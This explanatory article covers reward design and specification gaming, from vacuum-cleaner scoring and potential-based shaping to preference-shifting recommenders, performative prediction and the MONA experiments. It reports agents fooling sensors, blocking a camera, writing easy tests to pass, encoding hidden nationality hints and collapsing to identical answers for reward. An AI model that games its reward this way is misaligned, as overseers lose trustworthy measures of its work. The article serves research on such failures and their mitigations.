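# Objectives that an agent can satisfy by changing the state they measure

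## Why designers score the state of the world, and what that assumes

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a program that picks the next video on a website. Designers usually give an agent an objective, a rule that turns what happens into a number, and build or train the agent to make that number large, rather than specifying its every move. Sometimes the agent can raise the number by changing what the number measures. A program scored on viewers' enjoyment can find videos they already like, or it can change what they like.

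The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from scores. At each step the agent takes an action, which may change the state, and then receives a reward, which is a single number. The state is everything about the agent's environment at a given moment that affects what happens next. If the environment includes people, the state includes their tastes and beliefs. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward.

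The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the training counts in that total. Many methods have no sharp cut-off and instead use a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. At $\gamma = 0$, only the present step counts, and researchers call such training myopic.

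### The vacuum cleaner

A designer can reward activity or results. An activity-based objective computes the score from what the agent does, such as the amount of dirt it collects. A state-based objective computes the score from the state of the world, however the agent brought it about. Activity is usually easier to count, but *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, shows how counting it can go wrong. In its example, an agent that vacuums a dirty floor is scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score.

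In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the agent can dump the dirt it has collected and clean it up again, so it doesn't need new dirt to keep scoring. The edition's remedy is to award one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. Suppose the floor has two clean squares and the agent starts with some dirt in its bag. If it alternates between dumping the dirt on one square and sucking it up for ten steps, it collects five loads. It scores 5 when points are given for dirt collected, while an idle agent scores 0. When points are given for clean squares, the idle agent scores 20 and the dumping agent scores 15, because one square is dirty after every other step.

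The textbook concludes from this case that designers should generally base the measure on what they want in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave. This is now standard teaching. *Rational Agents (Ch. 2)*, a set of University of Minnesota lecture slides, repeats the dumping example and scores its own cleaner by subtracting 50 points for each dirty room and 1 for each move. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the same problem in soccer, where an agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win.

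### Rewards that no loop can raise

The dumping agent profits from a loop. The floor ends as it began, and the score has grown. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of a reward that rules such profits out. Their question came from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner whose real reward arrives too rarely to learn from. Which extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged? Their answer starts from a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every state. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

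$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They also proved that any other reward designers add to transitions between states may change the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$) the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show how the changes add up along a path through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$:

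$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \cdots + [\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. A path that ends where it started therefore earns exactly zero, however long it is. Jenner and colleagues compare this to conservative force fields in physics, such as gravity, where the energy a journey takes depends only on where it starts and ends.

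For the vacuum cleaner, the potential could be minus the amount of dirt on the floor. Sucking up one unit of dirt then gives a reward of 1, and dumping it gives a reward of −1. The faulty objective gives the same reward for sucking up dirt but does not penalize dumping it. Randløv and Alstrøm made the same omission in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

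In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) quotes their report and illustrates the problem with a simple numerical example. Each move along a row of positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction raises the reward for a forward move to 2, while a backward move still gives −1. A trip forward and back then nets 1, so an agent can earn more than 100 by repeating it enough times. If a backward move also loses 3, the round trip nets −2, the same as with no bonus.

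With discounting ($\gamma$ below 1), the shaping rewards around a closed loop no longer sum to exactly zero, and individual steps may still bring positive rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. But over an endless run with a bounded potential, shaping adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every policy's total, so no policy gains by going around the loop. In tasks that end, the potential of the final state must not depend on the agent's actions, and designers usually set it to zero.

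The theorem concerns a term that designers add to an existing task reward, and it does not show that the task reward is the right one. The sum depends only on the first and last states on the path, so it is the same whether the agent reached the better state by work or by a trick.

The textbook's points for clean squares reward the level of cleanliness at every step, while a potential rewards a change in cleanliness once, when it happens. The vacuum cleaner gains nothing by dumping dirt under either scheme. But under a reward for the level, a lasting change in the state earns reward at every step until the horizon, so a longer horizon makes the change worth more.

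### The floor and the sensor reading

Both schemes need a number for how clean the floor is, which Russell and Norvig concede is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. A designer might get this number from a camera, a log file or a count of clicks. The measured state is the part of the state from which the designer computes the score, and it may be much smaller than the part the designer cares about. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* calls for scoring states of the environment rather than states of the agent, because an agent that graded itself could achieve a perfect score by deluding itself. An external sensor removes that problem, but many states of the world can still produce the same reading. For example, a camera cannot distinguish a clean floor from a rug that matches it.

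Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated such a rug in a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and one disposal bin. The agent can move, pick up dirt, drop it in the bin, or cover it. The sensor score counts the cells that do not read as dirty, and the true score counts the loads that reach the bin. Once the agent stands on the dirt, covering it takes one action, whereas cleaning it up requires carrying it to the bin. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. Their average sensor scores were almost the same, at 24.0 (the maximum) for the policy that always covered dirt and 23.9 for the one that always delivered it to the bin, but their average true scores were 0 and 3.6.

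Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor alone, using one fixed layout. After 500 practice runs, it reached a sensor score of 23 and a true score of 0, having covered two patches and delivered nothing. The training reward was the change in the sensor's count at each step, plus a potential-based bonus for approaching dirt or the bin. This kind of reward prevents the vacuum cleaner's loop, but the agent could raise its score without a loop because the sensor reads dirt as clean once it is covered.

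In a world this small, a designer can list every way to fool the sensor, though designers of larger systems seldom have such a list. Dirt disappears from the sensor's reading when the agent covers it, delivers it, or is still carrying it at the end of the run. The sensor's gain therefore equals the true score plus the number of patches covered or still being carried. Osei penalized those patches and added demonstrations of honest cleaning to the training. The resulting policy covered no patches and achieved a true score of 2 out of a possible 4.

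### What the protection takes for granted

Scoring the state protects a designer under two conditions. One is that shortcuts to a high-scoring state take the agent about as much effort as the intended work. The textbook's simple cleaning agent meets this condition because it has no way to hide dirt and can get a clean floor only by cleaning it. Before calling the agent rational, the later edition of *Intelligent Agents* stipulates that its only actions are moving left, moving right and sucking, that clean squares stay clean, and that it correctly perceives whether its square is dirty.

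Whether an agent takes a shortcut depends on how hard the shortcut is compared with doing the task as intended, so a shortcut can become attractive merely because the task gets harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports evidence consistent with this. It tested five language models in text-based games that let the researchers detect when a model gained its score by illegitimate means. For most of the models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with the difficulty of the task. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

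The other condition is that the agent cannot change the standard by which the state is judged. The usual formalism of reinforcement learning assumes this by placing the computation of reward outside the agent, where the agent cannot alter it at will. The condition holds well enough for cleaning a floor, because vacuuming does not change what counts as clean. It is less likely to hold when the standard is people's interest, approval or taste. These determine how good the state is, but they are also part of the state, so the agent's actions can change them. Researchers study parts of this problem under several names, including auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it receives, and changing reward functions, in which the agent's actions alter the preferences it should serve.

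### Two items and ten steps

An invented example shows both conditions failing at once. A recommender, a program that chooses what to show a user, shows one item at each of ten steps and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The user always clicks item A with probability 0.6. The probability for item B starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 with each showing until it reaches 0.9, because the user is acquiring a taste for it. The table compares a recommender that shows only A with one that shows only B.

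| Step | Click probability of B | Expected clicks so far, only A | Expected clicks so far, only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The totals tie at step five, and B leads from step six. No mixture of the two items beats 7.5. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) restates a 2016 theorem by Heidari and colleagues about choices of this kind, in which an option's payoff never falls and changes only when the agent picks that option. The best plan is then to stick with whichever option has the highest total payoff over the horizon.

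That plan requires knowing in advance how B will develop, but a learner can find out. Metelli and colleagues propose an algorithm that tries each option twice, then rates it by its latest payoff plus a forward projection of its latest increase. If the recommender could observe exact click probabilities, the algorithm would rate B at 0.8 and A at 0.6 after showing each item twice, show B from the fifth step onwards, and finish with 6.9 expected clicks. If it could observe only whether the user clicked each time, it would need many more showings. The algorithm doesn't represent the user's tastes or a plan to alter them.

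The example also shows that an agent gains by changing a state when the reward it gives up to do so is smaller than the extra reward the changed state yields within the horizon. Showing B instead of A loses 0.2 expected clicks at the first step and 0.1 at the second, and breaks even at the third, so the agent gives up 0.3 expected clicks to change the user's taste. After that, B brings in more than A, by 0.1 at the fourth step, 0.2 at the fifth and 0.3 at each later one, which adds up to 1.8 by step ten. A recommender that left tastes alone could match B's total only by finding an item that the user already clicks with probability 0.75.

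Whether changing the user's tastes is worthwhile depends on the horizon as much as on the user. Over four steps, the later gain from showing B is only 0.1, which is less than the early loss, so A is the better choice. A myopic recommender compares only the first step, 0.6 for A against 0.4 for B, and never shows B. Over an infinite horizon with discounting, B becomes the better choice once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.71. Russell and Norvig advise judging the vacuum cleaner over the long run, since a measure that covers only the first hour favours agents that start fast and then do little. That advice suits floor cleaning, but when the state includes tastes, a long horizon also makes the early loss worth accepting.

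All these totals count clicks by the user's tastes at the moment of clicking, and other standards rank the items differently. Each showing of B is worth 0.4 by the user's initial tastes, so ten showings score 4.0, below A's 6.0. Each is worth 0.9 by the user's final tastes, so B scores 9.0 while A stays at 6.0. Someone who has slowly come to enjoy a difficult composer would probably choose the later standard, and someone who has drifted into a habit they used to dislike might choose the earlier one, even though their click records could be identical.

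## A predictor that makes its own data easier to predict

The myopic recommender in the two-item example never changed the user's taste. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested short-horizon training as a safeguard in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* and found that it can fail even when the reward stays the same, because of how a training method selects among learners or averages their past rewards.

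A program that predicts people's behaviour can become more accurate by modelling people better or by making them easier to predict. The idea goes back to *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues. The University of Cambridge's 2019 announcement of a talk on it gives the example of an agent that predicts when someone wants coffee and has learned that the person drinks it in the morning. When the person tries to sleep in, the agent learns to wake them up.

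Distributional shift is a change over time in the data a system receives. Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a shift caused by the system's own behaviour. A program that learned to predict car crashes in summer faces a distributional shift when snow falls, but this is not ADS because the program did not cause the snow. Most machine learning methods assume that ADS does not happen, because they treat each example as an independent draw from one fixed distribution.

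ADS comes in two kinds, which can be described using $x$ for a user and $y$ for what that user clicks. Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, or who the users are. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and lose moderate ones. Its predictions can then become more accurate even though no reader has changed their mind, and the readers who left no longer appear in the data. Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, or what a given user wants. For example, people who have seen a fake news story once are more likely to believe it later, and are presumably more interested in similar stories.

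Some systems are meant to cause ADS. A program that warns drivers of imminent collisions works by getting them to brake, which makes its predictions false. Krueger and colleagues contrast this with a hospital model that rated asthma patients at lower risk from pneumonia. These patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the model to give them less care would have harmed them. Research on performative prediction also covers models that change what they predict, while Krueger and colleagues ask which training methods lead a learner to exploit such changes.

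### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would perform the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

Suppose some readers of a news site are harder for its recommender to predict than others. The recommender then has an incentive to drive them away, because its accuracy would rise if they left. Training based only on the current click may hide this incentive, since it never connects a recommendation with the later change in readership. Another training method might reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not act on it, perhaps because working out which articles repel those readers is too hard, or because other strategies raise accuracy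 more.

Machine learning developers routinely hide incentives. A model would score better on a test if it had memorized the answers, so developers keep the test data out of its training. The incentive remains, but the model cannot learn the behaviour. Hiding an incentive to change people's preferences likewise does not forbid such changes or create an incentive to prevent them. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this, because people also change their preferences in response to good arguments and evidence.

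A learner might leave users alone because its training hides the incentive to influence them, or because it is too weak to exploit that incentive. To separate these explanations, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In each, the learner can accept a lower score now to make the next step easier, and it passes if it does not make that trade.

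### Two tests of short-sightedness

One test uses supervised learning, in which a learner adjusts its predictions to match known answers. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, which both average zero. The variance of $y_2$, a measure of how widely it scatters, is always 1. The variance of $y_1$ depends on a hidden state. It is $\sigma^2$ in one state and zero in the other, where $y_1$ is always 0 and so easy to predict. The next step is in this easy state only when the learner's current prediction for $y_2$ is above 0.5.

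The loss is the squared error. If a target has mean 0 and variance $v$, predicting the number $a$ costs on average

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-a)^2] = v + a^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, predicting the true mean of 0 for both targets gives an expected loss of $1 + 1 = 2.0$ per step. Predicting just above 0.5 for $y_2$ raises the loss on that target to about 1.25. The loss on $y_1$ is still 1 on the first such step, for a total of about 2.25, but it drops to 0 from the next step, leaving a total of about 1.25. The learner has to keep making this false prediction, because the hard state returns as soon as it stops. Over two steps, the false prediction gives a total loss of about 3.5, compared with 4.0 for predicting 0, so a two-step horizon is long enough for the false prediction to have the lower total loss.

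The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Here a single agent plays against its own previous move, and its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so cooperating is better when the next step counts for more than half as much as the present one. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. A myopic agent should defect. Defecting passes this test because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve the state.

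Plain training passed both tests. In the supervised test, each update reduces the error on the numbers just seen, and a false prediction for $y_2$ never reduces that error on average. In the game, Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them, with the discount factor at zero. The agent's policy is a single probability of defecting. While that probability stays the same, the present move is unrelated to the previous one, so defecting earns 1/2 more on average than cooperating, and the agent learns to defect.

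### How selection among learners brings foresight back

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT), which runs many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, PBT ranks the learners by performance, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly alters settings such as how fast each one learns. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts how an inner loop learns. PBT's outer loop is unusually powerful because it copies what the learners have learned as well as their settings.

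Like the myopic inner loop, PBT used only an immediate score, ranking the learners by their last step in each interval. But that step starts from a state that the learner helped to create. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it earns about 0 where a habitual defector earns −1/2. In the supervised test, a learner that has been predicting just above 0.5 has an average loss of 1.25, against 2.0 for an honest one. PBT therefore copies learners whose past behaviour has put them in a good state, although each would score better on that last step by behaving myopically.

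Krueger and colleagues trace an example with five learners and no inner loop, in which PBT selects after every step. All five cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defecting and earns 1/2. PBT then replaces one of the others with a copy of the defector. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2, so defecting raises a learner's rank for only one step. Under the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2 on the third step, PBT begins to replace them with cooperators, and from the sixth step all five cooperate again.

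In the experiments, failure became more common as the population grew and the interval shrank. Larger populations are more likely to contain a learner that happens to give up present reward, and shorter intervals give PBT more chances to copy it. The failures occurred even with an interval of one step, so a longer horizon in the outer loop cannot be the whole explanation. The other suspected cause is the correlation between a learner's policy and its state.

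Krueger and colleagues tested these explanations separately. They replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the summed reward over an interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer horizon was the cause.

To test the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. The agent gave future rewards no weight and chose at random one time in ten. Each estimate averaged all the rewards that had followed that action, across different periods of the run. Cooperating earns about −0.05 while the agent mostly cooperates, and defecting earns about −0.45 while it mostly defects, so defecting can look worse although it always earns more from the same state. Occasional defections during a cooperative period earn about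 0.45 and raise the estimate for defecting until the agent switches, but a run of defections soon lowers that estimate again.

Krueger and colleagues first describe five Q-learning runs, three of which failed in this way, with the agent cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. In a larger set of thirty runs that includes those five, ten failed. Both estimates stayed near −0.07 in the failed runs, and cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. But the failures depended on starting the agent in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect.

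In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners of this type in environments that respond to the learner's own policy. They proved that such a learner can converge to a policy only if every action it takes is the best one given that policy. In the game against one's past self, defecting is always the best action for the present step. If the theorem carries over to this game, the failed runs had not converged to cooperation, even though they kept returning to it.

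### A toy news site

Krueger and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with both kinds of ADS by simulating a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, in proportion to their interest in the top article, and their interest in that type of article always grows. The network is trained only to predict the click.

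Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without PBT, and matched the random starting conditions. PBT selected learners for accuracy every ten steps. It made the recommenders more accurate sooner and made the user base and the users' interests change faster. Interests also ended up further from where they began. The user base usually shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

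Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated users to change, so the experiment cannot show that real readers would. The researchers acknowledge this, but say their point is the comparison between conditions. The users follow the same rules in both, and adding PBT increases the shift. This answers the objection that the result was built in, but it does not show how large the effect would be for real readers, whose interest in a topic does not grow every time they see it.

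PBT's recommenders were also more accurate, and a better recommender might move tastes more because it shows people more of what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared shift at equal levels of accuracy. PBT caused more shift only above 60% accuracy and caused less at low accuracy. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. This comparison is weaker evidence than the matched trials, because the shift makes users easier to predict and so affects accuracy. The results held only when the user types started out about equally common and the user base changed faster than individual interests.

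### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy at each step, so at step $t$ learner $i$ is in copy $(i + t) \bmod N$. If $N$ is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round. Whatever a learner does to its environment then affects the score of the learner that follows.

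Suppose three learners play the game against past moves, where A always cooperates and B and C always defect. Under swapping, A enters the copy that B has just left, B follows C, and C follows A. After the first step, their rewards are:

| Learner | Reward without swapping | Reward with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| A (cooperates) | 0 | −1 |
| B (defects) | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| C (defects) | −1/2 | 1/2 |

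A has the highest reward without swapping, so selection would copy it, but it has the lowest reward with swapping because C collects the benefit of A's cooperation. In the experiments, swapping brought the results of both unit tests nearly back to those of plain training, and it prevented all the Q-learning failures. The main exception was PBT with ten learners and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

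In the news simulation, swapping had no significant effect on the rate or extent of ADS under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. All copies of the simulation start with the same users, but those users then change differently in each copy. A recommender swapped into another copy gets users shaped by other recommenders, so what worked in the last copy may not work there. Krueger and colleagues concluded that swapping does not suit this environment. Swapping also assumes that the copies do not influence one another, which would be hard to ensure among readers of a real news site. Later work used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives, which train a recommender to ignore its influence on users.

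### Short horizons in language models

Training methods that select on relative performance are still in use. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* describes one that trains a language model under several system prompts at once. An outer loop selects and recombines the prompts using ratings that carry over between rounds. The method is meant to improve performance, and it does not test for ADS.

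More recent experiments have tested the short horizon as a safeguard. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests, which another model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the program and earned reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests, so the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, such as a set of tests that all had the same answer. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

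MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains each step only on that step's reward. The rewards were the same as before, but later rewards no longer reinforced writing easy tests. The model collected less total reward but wrote programs that did better on the held-back tests. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that such training removes the instrumental control incentive over later states and rewards, which is the incentive to influence them in order to raise the score. An incentive to influence the present reward remains, for instance by misleading the person who gives it.

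In another of their environments, Camera Dropbox, an agent moves boxes on a small grid. It should push one box into a hole, where a camera sees the box and ends the run. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and score twice. Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent became more likely to block the camera as its horizon grew. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from their published data for a neural network. Under ordinary training, the network cheated in 91.5% of runs and did the intended task in 7.7%. Under MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9% of runs.

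A short-sighted agent still needs guidance about what will be useful later. In MONA, an overseer provides it by scoring each action on how promising it looks, before seeing the outcome. The 99.9% figure depends on an overseer with perfect foresight. When Heath replaced that overseer with a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of runs. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the low figure to too little training.

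Approval based on outcomes can undo the protection, as Farquhar and colleagues found in a simulated loan office. A model had to summarise each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and MONA did not. But the hints returned when the approval score for a summary came from having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision. The formal horizon was still one step, as it was with PBT, but the approval score depended on the later decision, just as PBT's ranking of the learners depended on the effects of earlier behaviour.

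### Targets that move within a single step

A short horizon does not protect against this when the learner can change its target and collect the reward in the same step. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward if its answer matched the most common answer. This can work because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. At its peak, the model's accuracy on other problems was about twice what it had been before training.

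On the hardest set of training problems, accuracy began to fall after about 400 to 600 steps, and the collapse coincided with a sudden rise in reward. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Its own answers set the target, so it could earn the highest possible reward by answering every problem identically, which can be easier to learn than mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar case with a science question about preparing a sugar solution. The model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

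*Co-rewarding* (2025) writes each question in two ways and uses the majority answer to one version as the target for the other. Training was more stable than with ordinary majority voting, and simply adding the rephrased questions to the training data did not have the same effect. The method resembles context swapping, except that the same model answers both versions, so the benefit does not pass to a different learner. It makes the collapse harder to reach but does not remove the incentive, because a model that answered 0 to everything would still earn full reward.

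Another approach is to give the model a bonus for exploring different answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested this with a small language model that answered 64 multiple-choice questions with single letters. In runs where the model collapsed, it mostly settled on the same letter for every question. A large enough bonus could reverse the collapse, but a smaller one could prevent it. In one version of the training, a model that still gave varied answers kept doing so with a bonus 0.50 to 0.88 times the calculated threshold for reversing a collapse.

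## A forecast that changes what it forecasts

People act on forecasts, so a forecast can change its own target even if nothing in the model's training rewards that. Suppose a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, which makes the repayments harder to meet and default more likely. A forecast can also make itself less accurate. When a navigation app forecasts a quick drive along a side road, drivers turn onto the road and it fills up.

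*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical framework for cases like these, in which a model's predictions guide decisions and the decisions change the data. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", performs an act instead of describing one. The data can change without anyone gaming the model. Some applicants rearrange their finances to get a better score from a credit model, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the drivers change the data without trying to manipulate anything.

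The bank's forecast is self-fulfilling and the app's is self-defeating, but we can't judge from either label whether a forecast did any good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. One flags patients who are likely to return soon after discharge, so that staff can follow up and keep them well. The other estimates the risk of death, and a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. An accuracy score counts the prevented readmission as an error and the death as a correct prediction.

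### Whether a public forecast can be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Let $R(p)$ be the outcome after someone publishes the forecast $p$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if $R(p) = p$. If $R$ has no jumps, at least one such forecast exists, because the graph of $R$ must meet the diagonal line $y = p$.

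Suppose the app's warnings put drivers off a side road, so that when it forecasts a jam there with probability $p$, the actual probability is $R(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$. If the app forecasts no risk, the probability of a jam is 0.8. But if it forecasts 0.8, enough drivers stay away to lower the probability to 0.32, and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 0.5 is accurate because the resulting probability is also 0.5.

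Drivers might instead react all at once, so that the road jams whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and stays clear otherwise. No single forecast is then correct. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can still be calibrated by randomizing, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. The app could choose with equal probability between 0.5 and a number just below it, such as 0.499. The road would then jam half the time, in line with forecasts of about one half, although a test that separated the two forecasts would show that the road always jams after 0.499 and never after 0.5. Perdomo's result requires only that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that forecasts don't change the characteristics they are based on. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how people will react, and in many cases needs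 no more data than for ordinary prediction.

However, a calibrated forecast can still have a high error. In an extreme case, anyone told that their chance of success is $p$ then has exactly that chance, so every forecast is calibrated. Telling everyone 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, which equals the variance of the outcomes, so the forecast explains none of the variation between people. Telling everyone 0, or everyone 1, gives no error. Perdomo proved that a perfectly calibrated predictor can have the highest loss of any available predictor. A forecaster scored on accuracy would do better by making people's outcomes certain, and would get the same score whether everyone succeeded or everyone failed.

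### Retraining until nothing changes

Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on data $z$. Perdomo and colleagues replace the usual fixed distribution of data with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution that results from deploying that model. The performative risk is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

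$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the data that follow, fit the best model to those data, and repeat:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, and in general it is a different model. A developer can check stability by fitting a new model to the data at hand and seeing whether it does better. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that certifying an optimum is much harder, because the developer must compare the model with every other model on the data each would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, since the data never provide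 evidence against them even when a better model exists.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the data or the parameters.
- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in $\theta$ at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\gamma$.
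- The distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive with $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Changing the parameters by some distance shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. The shift is the average distance one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other.

Sensitivity limits how far a new model moves the data, smoothness limits how far the data move the gradient, and strong convexity limits how far the gradient moves the best model. So each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Since this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero.

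Retraining can fail to converge if any one condition is missing. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where the sensitivity is too high. The data sit at $z = \varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is $-\beta\theta z + \frac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$, so each retraining multiplies the parameter $\theta$ by $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Starting from 1, the parameter shrinks toward zero if this factor is 0.5 (1, 0.5, 0.25) and keeps growing if it is 1.5 (1, 1.5, 2.25).

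Without strong convexity, even a tiny reaction can prevent retraining from converging. Perdomo and colleagues use the loss $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and the outcome $y$ equal to $\varepsilon\theta$. For a fixed outcome, the loss is linear in $\theta$, so its minimum lies at one end of the range. A positive $\theta$ produces positive outcomes, which make −1 the best choice. Deploying −1 then makes 1 the best choice, so retraining alternates between the two ends forever.

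A loss that is not smooth can cause the same flipping. Suppose the best parameter is 1 when the data lie above zero and −1 otherwise, and each model pushes the data slightly to the opposite side of zero. The next model's parameter will then have the opposite sign, however small the push. The road that jams whenever the forecast is below 0.5 violates the sensitivity condition, because a tiny change in the forecast can change the traffic completely. A developer who kept retraining on that road would forecast 1, then 0, then 1 again.

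### A biased coin
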